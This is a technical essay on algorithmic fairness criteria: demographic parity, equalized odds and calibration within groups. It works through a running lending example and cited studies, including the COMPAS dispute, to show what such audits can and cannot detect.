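Δ(x) = Pr(S = 1 | X = x)/p₁ − Pr(S = 2 | X = x)/p₂

(They rescale it, which makes no difference to the solution.) Δ is positive where group 1 is over-represented and negative where group 2 is. The optimal rule pairs people from the two regions and gives both members of a pair the same score, an average of their true chances with weights 1/|Δ|. It chooses the pairs to make the total of

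(f*(x₁) − f*(x₂))² ÷ (|Δ(x₁)| + |Δ(x₂)|)

as small as possible.

The weights account for who is affected by a change in score. Where Δ is close to zero, many people from both groups share the same features, so changing their score hurts all of them and does little for parity. The optimal rule therefore keeps the score closer to the truth for people with ambiguous features, an adjustment that Chzhen and Schreuder's plain average leaves out.

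In the running example, the best pairing matches an applicant at a distance r below 1/2 with one at the same distance above it. The resulting score is

1/2 + (x − 1/2)²

This rule satisfies demographic parity because the distance from 1/2 is uniform between 0 and 1/2 in both groups. Divol and Gaucher's theorem assumes that f* and Δ can vary separately, which they can't here because both are functions of x. The lower bound in their proof still applies, and this rule attains it.

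| True chance x | Chzhen and Schreuder's f | Best group-blind score | g in group 1 | g in group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.66 | 0.21 | 0.06 |
| 0.25 | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.38 | 0.16 |
| 0.75 | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.86 |

The best group-blind score gives applicants with a 10% chance of repaying the same score as those with a 90% chance, and it gives its top score of 0.75 both to people who are certain to repay and to people who are certain to default. Its departure is 17/240, or 0.071, which is 8.5 times that of g and only slightly below the best constant's 0.076.

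It also fails the criterion of equal group risks, with departures of 23/240 in group 1 and 11/240 in group 2. The predictor f has a departure of 25/240 in both groups. An audit that required both criteria would reject the better model and pass f, which is less accurate for each group.

Having only one feature is an extreme case. With more features that predict the group, the optimal rule could get closer to g, and it would match g if those features determined the group completely. Generali Lince and colleagues report that predicting each applicant's group and then applying the group-aware correction generally fails to achieve parity. In their illustration, this method left the gap between the groups' score distributions in place.

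### Experiments with group-blind learners

Lipton and colleagues compare a group-blind parity method with explicit group thresholds, in which the developer estimates each person's chance of a positive outcome and sets a different cut-off for each group. They prove that, for given selection rates, group thresholds are at least as accurate as any group-blind rule. Once the number of places for each group is fixed, the most accurate choice is to select the people with the highest chances in each group, and a group-blind rule generally selects some people who aren't among them.

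In graduate admissions data where some admitted women had been relabelled as rejected, an ordinary classifier gave women an impact ratio of 0.714. The group-blind method raised this to at most 0.776. At the same accuracy, group thresholds reached 0.783, which is barely higher, but they could also reach about 1.00 with a further accuracy loss of less than 1%.

They then repeated the comparison on five public datasets, holding back half of each for testing. Each ratio below is the protected group's rate of positive predictions divided by the other group's.

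| Dataset | People | Ratio, ordinary | Ratio, group-blind | Ratio, group thresholds | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, group-blind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 32,561 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.53 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Marketing | 45,211 | 0.82 | 1.02 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Credit default | 30,000 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Employee attrition | 1,470 | 0.65 | 0.69 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
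| Customer attrition | 7,043 | 0.49 | 0.84 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.79 |

Lipton and colleagues set the thresholds to match the accuracy of the group-blind method. The thresholds did much better on four datasets and about the same on marketing. On income and credit, the group-blind method moved the ratio further from 1. These failures are partly due to the one group-blind method they tested, which only approximates the parity constraint, so the theorem is better evidence than the table about group-blind methods in general. The credit comparison also favors the thresholds, since they could lose eight points of accuracy to reach parity.

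*Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020) adds that a group-blind learner can reach parity by favouring applicants in sub-fields that more women have historically chosen, such as human-computer interaction, over applicants in male-dominated sub-fields, such as machine learning. The paper warns that this could amplify the injustice the correction is meant to address.

### Different models with the same group statistics

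Reordering also means that two models can match on every group statistic but produce different decisions for nearly everyone. In the running example, f and 1 − f are both group-blind, and in each group both have scores uniform between 1/4 and 3/4 and a departure of 5/48. With a cut-off of 1/2, each model rejects every applicant the other accepts.

This pair is contrived, and both models are poor. Long, Hsu and colleagues (2023) show in *Arbitrariness Lies Beyond the Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* that accurate models can disagree in a similar way. They construct models that have the same error rate in every group but make mistakes on different people. With ten models that are each 90% accurate, every person can get a wrong answer from exactly one of them, so which applicants get a wrong answer depends on which model the firm happens to deploy.

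To measure how much real training methods disagree, Long and colleagues also trained ten models on the same data, changing only the random seed, and then applied methods that reduce gaps in true and false positive rates. When predicting student performance, the original models mostly agreed. After the correction, about half of the students still got consistent predictions, but predictions for 20% were about as consistent as coin flips.

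The same pattern appeared in a sample of 50,000 records from Brazil's college entrance exam. The corrections cut the average gap in error rates between racial groups from 0.28 to 0.04, and accuracy fell only from 67% to 66%, which is a very good result by the usual measures. But two of the methods made scores much more variable across seeds for half of the people and less variable for the other half.

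These experiments targeted error rates rather than demographic parity, and the results depended on the method. One correction produced models that agreed on 90% of people. Averaging several corrected models also reduced the variation to the level of the uncorrected models while keeping group gaps small, using 30 models per average on the Brazilian data and 17 on the student data. Long and colleagues have no proof that averaging always preserves the group criterion, so a developer would have to test the averaged model again. Averaging also makes scores more consistent, but not necessarily closer to f*.

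### When parity is the aim

Parity can still be a reasonable choice, because departing from f* is a drawback only to the extent that someone wants f*. In an example from Chzhen and colleagues, an employer may want the same distribution of salary offers in both groups because it thinks current market salaries are discriminatory. A public body might also value equal access to a benefit for its own sake and accept some prediction error to achieve it.

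If the model can use S, parity may reduce accuracy only slightly. In the running example, f* has a squared error of 1/6, and g raises it by 5%. The best group-blind rule raises it by 42.5%. Most of that increase comes from the ban on using the group, so a regulator who wants parity should probably examine the ban before concluding that parity reduces accuracy too much.

Lipton and colleagues add that openly set thresholds are easier to debate than a constraint hidden in training. The developer keeps an undistorted estimate of each person's chance, and the policy choice is visible in the thresholds. The developer can also require that nobody in the disadvantaged group loses a place they would otherwise have had.

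The objection to group-aware rules is that they treat equally promising people differently. Under g, two applicants with the same 25% chance of repaying score 0.38 and 0.16 because they belong to different groups. Lipton and colleagues accept that some people will see this as discrimination in itself, and that whether they are right depends on the history of the groups involved. A group-blind rule avoids this inequality, but only by creating unjustified differences within each group, which I find harder to defend to the people affected.

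Moving every score halfway from f* to g achieves partial parity. It halves the gap between the groups at each rank with only a quarter of the departure that full parity requires, 1/480 instead of 1/120. Generali Lince and colleagues show that the way a developer measures the remaining gap determines whose scores change. A penalty on squared distances between scores changes most people's scores a little. A penalty on the share of people with unmatched scores enforces parity for some people and leaves others alone, because it skips any pair that would require too large a departure to match.

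Another option is to enforce parity only in the tails of the distribution, as Le Nhat, Denis and Hebiri (2026) do in *Demographic Parity Tails for Regression*. A lender that automatically rejects the lowest scores and offers its best rates to the highest could equalize the groups' score distributions in those ranges and leave the middle alone. Its model would fail a test of full demographic parity, even if the groups had the same score distribution wherever scores affected a decision.

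## What selection-rate and error-rate tests can detect

A lender can fail the four-fifths rule even if it makes no mistakes. In the running example, a lender that approved everyone who would repay and nobody else would approve half of group 1 and two-thirds of group 2. The impact ratio for group 1 would then be 0.75, below the rule's threshold of 0.8.

Hardt and colleagues object to demographic parity partly because a perfect predictor can violate it. They prefer equalized odds because a perfect predictor always satisfies it, with a true positive rate of 100% and a false positive rate of 0% in every group.

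Equalized odds is meant to make lenders, rather than borrowers, bear the consequences of poor predictions. A lender that maximizes profit may not think it worthwhile to learn to recognize good borrowers in a small group, and those borrowers then miss out on loans. If the lender has to satisfy equalized odds, its poor predictions for the small group also limit how well it can select borrowers in the large group, which gives it a reason to collect better data.

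### Setting a cut-off for each group

Hardt and colleagues keep the lender's scores and change only the cut-offs. Plotting a group's true positive rate against its false positive rate at every possible cut-off gives that group's ROC curve. Lowering the cut-off moves the lender up and to the right along the curve, because it approves more of the people who would repay and more of those who would default.

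Equal opportunity requires only the true positive rates to match, and one cut-off per group is enough for that. Equalized odds also requires the false positive rates to match, so the lender needs a point that it can reach in both groups. If the two groups' ROC curves meet only at the corners, where the lender approves nobody or everybody, it has to randomize. It picks two cut-offs for a group, approves everyone above the higher one, rejects everyone below the lower one, and approves people in between with a fixed probability. This lets it reach any point between that group's curve and the diagonal, which represents approving people at random. The points it can reach in both groups are therefore those under both curves.

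In the running example, group 2's ROC curve lies below group 1's because good and bad borrowers are harder to tell apart in group 2. The equalized-odds rule that makes the most correct decisions approves group 2 applicants when x is above 0.588. In group 1, it can approve everyone above 0.589, reject everyone below 0.246, and toss a fair coin for the rest. The true positive rate is then 0.80 and the false positive rate 0.37 in both groups. At the same false positive rate, the lender could have approved 85% of the good borrowers in group 1. Instead, it decides about a third of that group's applications by coin toss so that its results there are no better than in group 2.

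Hardt and colleagues used 301,536 US credit scores from 2003 to estimate how each criterion would affect the profit of a lender that makes money on applicants whose default risk is below 18%. The lender would earn 99.3% of the maximum profit with one cut-off for all races, 92.8% under equal opportunity, 80.2% under equalized odds and 69.8% under parity. The order can differ in other cases. In the running example, the best rule with parity is 73.5% accurate, slightly more than the best rule with equalized odds, which is 72.8% accurate.

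### From a good estimate to a fair classifier

To get the best classifier under any oblivious criterion, a developer needs only two facts about each person: their group, and the average outcome among people with the same features and group, E[Y | X, S]. (In the running example this average equals f*.) Hardt and colleagues prove this for yes-or-no outcomes with a substitution:

1. Take any classifier that satisfies the criterion.
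2. For each applicant, discard the features and keep only the group and the value of E[Y | X, S].
3. Draw new features at random from people with the same group and the same value, and apply the original classifier to those.

The substitution does not change the applicant's chance of repaying, so the joint distribution of outcome, group and decision stays the same. The criterion and the average loss depend only on that distribution. The new classifier is therefore exactly as accurate as the old one, and exactly as fair by that criterion, although it may decide differently about particular people.

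A good estimate of the best score is nearly as useful as the best score itself. Suppose d is the largest difference between the shares of people above the same cut-off under the lender's score and the best score, across all cut-offs and combinations of group and outcome. Hardt and colleagues show that the lender can build a classifier with equalized odds whose average loss is at most 2√2 · d above the optimum. If d is 0.02, that is at most 5.7 extra errors per 100 decisions.

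Setting separate cut-offs for each group works well in practice. In *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, Cruz and Hardt (2023) trained 11,000 models on six datasets, mostly from US census surveys. They included five popular fairness methods that alter the training data or the training process. To compare the quality of the models' underlying scores fairly, they also reset each model's cut-offs to maximize accuracy. They then took the most accurate model on each dataset, ignoring fairness, and set group cut-offs on its scores. At every level of error-rate disparity, this matched or beat all the other methods they tested. Cruz and Hardt suggest that modern methods for tabular data already produce scores close to Bayes-optimal.

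A correction for equalized odds has to start from a good estimate of the outcome's probability, and an accurate yes-or-no prediction may not be enough. *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors* (Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues, 2017) gives an example in which group membership matches the outcome slightly more often than the only available feature does, say 95% of the time against 90%. The most accurate yes-or-no classifier then uses only the group. Correcting its output to satisfy equalized odds requires ignoring that output, which leaves an error rate of 50%. A classifier that used only the feature would have satisfied equalized odds with an error rate of 10%.

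The developer can still turn a good estimate into a good fair classifier, and *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off* (2026) uses the same kind of group cut-offs on the conditional probability. But an auditor cannot infer from a classifier's fairness that the estimate behind it is good. As with the ranking method for parity, a lender could apply the procedure to useless scores and still satisfy equalized odds exactly. Hardt and colleagues note that a classifier can be nearly the best one that satisfies their criterion without being good in an absolute sense.

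### A coin passes and the most accurate rule fails

Turning the running example's scores into decisions shows how far an auditor might go wrong. Suppose a lender approves everyone who scores at least 1/2 on Chzhen and Schreuder's predictor f. The lender then approves people with x between 0.146 and 0.5 or above 0.854, who make up half of each group.

In group 1, the share that the lender approves and that repays is the integral of x over the two intervals:

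½ [(0.5² − 0.146²) + (1 − 0.854²)] = 0.25

In group 1, 25% of people are approved and repay, and another 25% are approved and default. Half the group repays and half defaults, so the true positive rate and the false positive rate are both 0.25 ÷ 0.5 = 0.5.

In group 2, where the density is 2x, this share is

⅔ [(0.5³ − 0.146³) + (1 − 0.854³)] = 1/3

Two-thirds of group 2 repays, and half of those repayers are approved, so the true positive rate is 0.5. The other approved people are 1/6 of the group, which is half of its defaulters.

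A lender that approved people by tossing a fair coin would produce the same joint distribution of outcome, group and decision. The table compares this rule with a cut-off of 1/2 on f* and with the most accurate rules that use group cut-offs to satisfy each criterion. Each pair of figures gives group 1 first.

| Rule | Selected | True positive rate | False positive rate | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
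| f at least 1/2 | 50%, 50% | 50%, 50% | 50%, 50% | 50% |
| f* at least 1/2 | 50%, 75% | 75%, 87.5% | 25%, 50% | 75% |
| Best with parity | 62%, 62% | 85%, 76% | 38%, 33% | 73.5% |
| Best with equal opportunity | 57%, 68% | 82%, 82% | 32%, 40% | 74.5% |
| Best with equalized odds | 58%, 65% | 80%, 80% | 37%, 37% | 72.8% |

The rule based on f* is 75% accurate in both groups, and no rule that uses X, with or without S, is more accurate. But its impact ratio is 0.67, so it fails the four-fifths rule. It also fails equalized odds, because the groups' true positive rates differ by 12.5 percentage points and their false positive rates by 25 points. An auditor who applied both criteria would approve the coin and reject f*.

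The error rates of f* differ between the groups even though the lender treats people the same if they have the same chance of repaying. Only a quarter of the defaulters in group 1 have x above 1/2, compared with half in group 2, where defaulters tend to have had better prospects and happened not to repay. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) calls this the problem of infra-marginality. A group's error rates depend on how far its members are from the cut-off, on both sides, as well as on how the lender treats people close to it. An auditor who sees unequal error rates therefore cannot easily tell discrimination from a difference in the distribution of risk.

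There is also a general reason why f behaves like a coin here. A group's selection rate is a weighted average of its two error-test rates:

selection rate = base rate × true positive rate + (1 − base rate) × false positive rate

If a rule satisfies both parity and equalized odds, all three rates are the same in both groups. Subtracting one group's equation from the other's gives

0 = (difference in base rates) × (true positive rate − false positive rate)

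When base rates differ between groups, a lender's decisions can pass both the selection-rate and error-rate tests exactly only if the true positive rate equals the false positive rate, which means the lender approves good and bad borrowers at the same rate. The textbook chapter *Classification* proves this for scores as well as decisions, provided that the outcome has only two values. An auditor who required exact equality on both tests would therefore pass only decisions that carry no information about the outcome.

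Real audits allow some tolerance, which changes the result a good deal. Matsui Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, show that in each group

|true positive rate − false positive rate| ≤ (gap in selection rates + larger gap in error rates) ÷ gap in base rates

where the "error rates" are the true and false positive rates. With a tolerance of 0.05 on every gap and base rates 1/6 apart, this difference can be as high as 0.6. The rule based on f* achieves only 0.5 in group 1 and 0.375 in group 2. The bound would therefore leave room for useful models, but it sets no minimum, so a coin would still pass.

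A test with a tolerance can also pass decisions that are worse than a coin flip. In group 2, f matches a fair coin exactly only because of the symmetry around a cut-off of 1/2. If the lender raised the cut-off to 0.6, it would approve 30% of each group. In group 1, it would still approve 30% of those who repay and 30% of those who default. In group 2, it would approve 28% of those who repay and 34% of those who default. The gaps between the groups are about 2 and 4 percentage points, within the same tolerance of 0.05.

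Adding more tests of this kind would not solve the problem in general. Matsui Smola and Smola prove that when two groups' features have different distributions, a model can pass any finite list of such tests and still fail another. Their standard is demanding because it counts any remaining difference between the groups as a possible source of unfairness. Even a model that matched f* exactly could fail this standard. The theorem therefore bears more on certifying fairness than on certifying accuracy.

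### Two different models with the same statistics

Even complete knowledge of outcomes, groups and scores leaves some questions open. Hardt and colleagues show this with two artificial lending scenarios. In both, the group S and the outcome Y are each 1 or −1, the two groups are the same size, and Y = 1 means the borrower repays.

In the first scenario, repayment depends on the group: 88% of people with S = 1 repay, against 12% of people with S = −1. The lender sees two features. One is a stand-in for the group, such as the language that the applicant speaks at home. The other is a financial record, which equals Y plus normally distributed noise with variance 1. The most accurate score is

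R* = record + S

The lender adds a point for members of one group and subtracts a point for members of the other. If one applicant from each group has a record of 0.5, their scores are 1.5 and −0.5. Many people would call this profiling. The best score that satisfies equalized odds is the record alone.

In the second scenario, the lender sees income, and repayment depends on income alone. A person with income z, on a suitably rescaled measure, repays with probability 1/(1 + e^(−2z)). Incomes differ between the groups, but the group adds nothing to the prediction once income is known. The most accurate score is simply

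R* = income

This score fails equalized odds because people who repay have higher incomes on average in one group than in the other. To satisfy equalized odds, the lender would have to use income − S. Two applicants with an income of 0.5 would then get scores of −0.5 and 1.5 because they belong to different groups.

| | Record scenario | Income scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Most accurate score | Record + group | Income |
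| Best score with equalized odds | Record | Income − group |
| Which score uses the group? | The most accurate one | The one with equalized odds |

Hardt and colleagues chose the distribution of income so that the statistics match. In the record scenario, the scores R* in group s form a mixture of two bell curves, centred on s + 1 for people who repay and s − 1 for people who default. They gave income the same mixture in the second scenario. By Bayes' rule, someone with an R* of r repays with probability 1/(1 + e^(−2r)) in the record scenario too, whatever their group. The joint distribution of outcome, group and R* is therefore the same in both scenarios. The score with equalized odds is R* − S in both, so including it doesn't reveal a difference either.

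An auditor with unlimited data on outcomes, groups and scores could not tell whether the lender adjusts its scores by group or judges people only by income. The auditor also could not tell whether a correction for equalized odds would remove the use of group membership or introduce it. Any verdict about R* in one scenario must also apply in the other. A calibration test would not distinguish the scenarios either, because it uses only the same three kinds of data.

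Adding the features to the auditor's table would not be enough alone. Hardt and colleagues point out that all the features can fit into one joint distribution, with income equal to the record plus the group. The auditor would also need to know what the columns mean and which ones influence the others. *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (2017) starts from this result and proposes causal models to distinguish such cases.

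In both scenarios, R* ranks people by their true chance of repaying but fails equalized odds. A failed test is therefore no more conclusive than a passed one. Hardt and colleagues accept this limitation and recommend using their criterion to find possible problems that need further investigation, not to prove fairness or unfairness.

### Requiring a minimum accuracy

A defender of these audits can reply that no competent auditor would approve a model that decides by coin flip. The eight proportions needed to test equalized odds also give the model's accuracy. With f, the lender is right 50% of the time in each group, while approving everyone would make it right 58% of the time overall. An auditor who required at least 70% accuracy in each group would reject f, and would accept the rule based on f* if it met the audit's fairness tolerance.

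At least one proposed audit design limits how much accuracy a fairness correction can lose. The main audit rule in Tomar (2025), *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, accepts a correction only if its accuracy is within one point of the ordinary model's. Tomar tested several corrections on four prediction tasks with US census data. Using group-specific cut-offs to achieve equalized odds reduced accuracy by 13.3 percentage points on average. The loss was spread across the population, so the cut-offs narrowed gaps largely by making predictions worse for everyone. They met the accuracy condition in only 1.7% of the cases where they narrowed a gap between races or sexes.

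The reply requires outcome data. An auditor who compares only selection rates, as New York City's rules for hiring tools require, cannot calculate accuracy. In the running example, that auditor sees selection rates of 50% for both groups under f, and 50% and 75% under f*, and has no information that could reverse the verdict.

An auditor who has outcome data still has to choose a minimum level of performance for the model. A fixed accuracy percentage can be too easy to reach. If 95% of applicants in every group repay, a lender that approves everyone is 95% accurate and satisfies both parity and equalized odds. The difference between the true and false positive rates is a better check because it is zero for both a coin flip and a lender that approves everyone. Tomar's approach of comparing a corrected model with an ordinary one also avoids a fixed percentage, but an outside auditor may not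 have the ordinary model, and that model may be poor.

Neither check measures how accurate a model could have been, and neither does the raw squared error. Suppose the applicants' files in the running example contained another feature that revealed exactly who would repay. A lender that ignored it and approved everyone with x of at least 1/2 would produce the same eight proportions, but its predictions would now be far from the true conditional expectation. *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels* (2026) proposes estimating the best possible trade-off from soft labels, which give each person's probability of an outcome instead of a yes or no. This would supply the missing benchmark, but an auditor with reliable soft labels would already have most of what they need to compare the model with the conditional expectation directly.

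Even a perfect benchmark for decisions would not show that the scores are close to f*. Suppose a lender gives a score of 0.51 to everyone with x of at least 1/2, and 0.49 to everyone else. With a cut-off of 1/2, this lender makes the same decisions as one using f*, and so achieves the highest possible accuracy. But someone who is certain to repay gets a score of only 0.51, and the average squared gap from f* is 0.078 in each group, compared with 0.083 for a model that gives everyone 1/2. An auditor who sees only approvals and rejections cannot distinguish this model from f*.

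## What calibration within groups adds

An auditor who sees both scores and later outcomes can check whether the scores are correct as probabilities. This check would catch the lender that gives everyone either 0.51 or 0.49. In the running example, among people who score 0.51, 75% of those in group 1 and 78% of those in group 2 repay.

Some authors, including Chouldechova (2017) in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, use a weaker definition of calibration than the one given earlier. They require the outcome rate at each score to be the same across groups, but not to equal the score. This weaker test is much easier to pass. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* gives the example of a score equal to one minus the true risk, which ranks everyone in reverse and still passes. That score fails the stronger test, because people with a score of 0.1 would have the outcome 90% of the time.

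### Testing the constructed predictor

In the running example, Chzhen and Schreuder's predictor f fails calibration badly, although with a cut-off of 1/2 it passed every earlier test except minimum accuracy.

| Score from f | Average score | Repayment rate, group 1 | Repayment rate, group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1/2 | 0.625 | 50% | 67% |
| Below 1/2 | 0.375 | 50% | 67% |

People with high scores repay no more often than people with low scores. We can also calculate the repayment rate at each exact score. Everyone who scores v has one of two true chances, one below 1/2 and one above, and v is the average of the two. In group 1, these people repay exactly half the time, whatever v is. In group 2, their repayment rate is

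3/4 − 4(v − 1/2)²

In group 2, the actual rate is 75% for a score of 0.5 but only 50% for the top score of 0.75. A loan officer would learn nothing from a group 1 applicant's score and could be misled by a group 2 applicant's score.

However, every model with demographic parity fails calibration when base rates differ. A score that is calibrated within each group averages to that group's base rate, so its averages differ between the groups, but parity requires them to be equal. The predictor g, which gets parity by averaging the scores of people with the same rank in each group, therefore fails calibration too, although it is much closer to f* than f is.

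The size of the failure is more informative. The squared calibration error is the average squared gap between a score and the outcome rate among people in the same group with that score. It is 0.008 for g and 0.038 for f. For g, this error is the whole departure from f*, because people in the same group get the same score only if they have the same true chance of the outcome. For f, it is barely a third of the departure, because f gives the same score to people with very different chances.

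### Why calibration and balanced scores conflict

Kleinberg and colleagues combine calibration within groups with two conditions on average scores:

- Balance for the positive class: people with Y = 1 have the same average score in both groups.
- Balance for the negative class: people with Y = 0 have the same average score in both groups.

The two balance conditions are versions of equalized odds for scores. For a lender, they mean that average scores are equal across groups among people who will repay, and also among people who will default.

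Kleinberg and colleagues prove that a score can meet all three conditions only if the groups have equal base rates or the features predict the outcome perfectly. To see why, let a be the average score of people with Y = 0 and b the average score of people with Y = 1. By the balance conditions, a and b are the same in both groups. In a group with base rate k, the average score is (1 − k)a + kb, and calibration makes this equal to k:

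(1 − k)a + kb = k

This has to hold for both groups' base rates, k₁ and k₂. Subtracting one equation from the other gives

(k₁ − k₂)(b − a) = k₁ − k₂

If the base rates differ, b − a must be 1. Putting this into the first equation gives a = 0 and b = 1. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so everyone with Y = 0 scores 0 and everyone with Y = 1 scores 1.

The proof uses calibration only to set each group's average score equal to its base rate. So the conflict remains even if a lender's scores are right on average within each group but wrong for individuals. If the base rates are equal, a model can meet all three conditions by giving everyone the base rate as their score, but a lender can't use those scores to distinguish who will repay from who won't.

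In the running example, f* is calibrated in both groups but not balanced. People who repay have an average score of 0.67 in group 1 and 0.75 in group 2, while people who default have an average score of 0.33 in group 1 and 0.50 in group 2. An auditor who required all three conditions would reject f* and every other model that uses X.

Kleinberg and colleagues also prove an approximate version. Suppose each condition holds to within a relative error of ε, and let

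h(ε) = √ε × max(1, 3√ε + 3/4)

Then either the base rates differ by at most h(ε), or people with Y = 1 have an average score of at least 1 − h(ε) in both groups. For an error of 1%, h is 0.105. The base rates in the running example differ by 0.167, so a model would have to give repayers in both groups an average score of at least 0.895, far above what f* gives them. For an error of 5%, h is 0.32, which is larger than the difference in base rates, so the theorem rules out nothing in this example.

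Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, measure the conflict more precisely. They consider scores that are calibrated over the whole population, though not necessarily within groups. For yes-or-no outcomes,

weighted imbalance + weighted miscalibration = mean squared error × [Pr(S = 2 | Y = 1) − Pr(S = 2 | Y = 0)]

The weights are larger at scores and outcomes where both groups are well represented. The bracket on the right depends only on the population, so a more accurate model has less total unfairness in this sense, counting both imbalance and miscalibration. For f* the total is 1/6 × (4/7 − 2/5), or 0.029, and all of it is imbalance. If the lender instead scored everyone at their group's base rate, the total would rise to 0.040.

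The total can be small even when individual violations are large, because violations in opposite directions cancel. But the identity gives auditors some reason to be wary of a correction that reduces accuracy. Elzayn and Goldin tested standard fairness methods on several public datasets and found that the ones that improved one measure tended to worsen another and increase the total.

The impossibility result does not always extend to outcomes with more than two values. Elzayn and Goldin give an example in which Y is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The model's only input is whether Y is above 1/2, and it predicts 0.75 if so and 0.25 if not. Group 1 makes up 90% of the people above 1/2 and 10% of those below, and within each half, group membership is unrelated to Y. The prediction is then calibrated within groups, and people with the same outcome always get the same prediction, even though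 the groups' average outcomes differ and the prediction is far from perfect. An auditor of a model that predicts salary therefore can't assume that the result for a two-valued outcome, such as loan repayment, applies.

### False positives and precision

A dispute about decisions prompted much of this work. COMPAS is a commercial tool that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS labelled Black defendants as high risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. The developer, Northpointe, replied that a high-risk label was equally reliable for both races.

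Chouldechova showed that both could be right. Let p be a group's base rate, and let precision be the share of people selected (or labelled high risk) who turn out to have Y = 1. The miss rate is the share of people with Y = 1 whom the rule does not select. In every group,

false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − precision)/precision × (1 − miss rate)

The identity equates two expressions for the share of a group that is selected by mistake. The first is (1 − p) × the false positive rate. The second is the share correctly selected, p × (1 − miss rate), times the ratio of mistaken to correct selections, (1 − precision)/precision.

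In the running example, a lender that approves everyone with f* of at least 1/2 has these figures:

| | Base rate | Precision | Miss rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 1/2 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 1 × 1/3 × 3/4 = 1/4 |
| Group 2 | 2/3 | 7/9 | 1/8 | 2 × 2/7 × 7/8 = 1/2 |

The false positive rates match those we calculated earlier for this rule.

If two groups have the same precision and the same miss rate, the ratio of their false positive rates equals the ratio of their odds of reoffending, p/(1 − p), where p is the share of a group that reoffends. In the Florida data that ProPublica collected, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended within two years. With equal precision and equal miss rates, the false positive rate would therefore have been about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. The actual ratio was larger because COMPAS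 missed a smaller share of Black reoffenders than of white reoffenders.

This arithmetic shows only that a tool with equal precision would produce unequal false positive rates when base rates differ. It does not show that COMPAS was fair or that its scores were close to the true probabilities.

Precision under f* is also unequal in the table, at 75% and 78%. Precision can differ between groups even when a lender bases its decisions on a calibrated score, because the people above the cut-off are further above it, on average, in one group than in the other. Benger and Ligett (2026), in *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores*, note that this happens even when the scores are true probabilities. They propose adjusting decisions so that both precision and the outcome rate among people not selected are equal across groups. An auditor who required equal precision would therefore reject the most accurate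 lender in the running example unless it adjusted its decisions.

The conflict applies only when one output has to meet every requirement. *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) avoids it by requiring the scores to be calibrated and the decisions based on them to have equal error rates. In the running example, f* with a single cut-off would not meet both requirements, but a lender could report f* as its score and equalize the error rates by using group cut-offs with some randomization. *On Fairness and Calibration* (2017) proves that a score can't itself be calibrated and also equalize two different weighted sums of its error rates across groups, unless base rates are equal or prediction is perfect.

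### When f* is calibrated within groups

Calibration might look like a better certificate than parity or equalized odds because f* can pass it. Among all people with f*(X) = v, the outcome rate is v by definition. This also holds within each group if Y is independent of S given X, as in the running example.

Without that condition, f* can fail calibration within groups. In the earlier case, everyone has the same features, but 60% of group 1 and 40% of group 2 repay. There f* is 0.5 for everyone, which is too low for group 1 and too high for group 2, and no group-blind model could do better.

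*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* reports a real case of this kind. COMPAS scores do not take sex into account, and women reoffend less often than men with similar criminal histories. In the Florida data, fewer than 50% of women with a score of seven reoffended, compared with more than 60% of men with the same score. Women with a seven reoffended about as often as men with a five. A calibration audit by sex would flag this gap, but an auditor could not tell from the gap whether the developer had built a poor model or had left out sex as an input.

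The remedy would differ, because more training data won't help if the features are the problem. The developer would then have to add better features or let the model use sex. Wisconsin uses sex-specific risk tools, and its Supreme Court has accepted the practice, reasoning that it improves accuracy.

### Accurate models are nearly calibrated

Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt (2018) prove in *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning* that a model close to the best possible prediction is also close to calibrated. Their benchmark is E[Y | X, S], which can use the group. A model's excess risk is its average squared gap from this benchmark. For a group-blind model, the excess risk equals the departure from f* plus whatever accuracy the group would add. In the running example the group adds nothing, so the excess risk equals the departure from f*.

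Let the calibration gap be the average absolute difference between a person's score and the outcome rate among people with the same score and group. For squared error, the argument is short. The outcome rate at a given score and group is the average of E[Y | X, S] over the people there. So the calibration gap is what remains of the model's errors after errors in opposite directions have cancelled. It can't be larger than the average size of the errors, which can't be larger than their root mean square:

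calibration gap ≤ √(excess risk)

If the excess risk is 0.0025, scores differ from the group's outcome rates by at most 0.05 on average. Liu and colleagues prove a more general bound, with an extra factor of at most 4, that also covers logistic loss and the weaker form of calibration. Their bound for a single group is 2√(excess risk ÷ the group's share) under squared error. With the same excess risk, this bound allows a gap of up to 0.5 for a group that makes up 4% of the population, so overall accuracy is weak evidence of calibration in small groups.

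They also show that the square root is necessary. In some settings, a model trained on n people has an excess risk of order 1/n but a calibration gap of order 1/√n. With a hundred times as much data, the excess risk would fall about 100-fold but the calibration gap only about 10-fold.

To test the theory, Liu and colleagues trained logistic regressions on 80% of a census dataset of 48,842 people to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. They did nothing to make the models fair. They sorted the scores into ten bands and compared outcome rates by sex and race. The models were close to calibrated, and only slightly less so when the researchers removed the group attribute (sex or race) from the inputs. Even then, the groups' 95% confidence intervals overlapped in every band.

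The calibration gap shrank as the researchers added training data or features, and for race it approached zero. The gap in average scores between people from different groups who had the same outcome did not shrink with more data, as we would expect from Kleinberg and colleagues' theorem when base rates differ.

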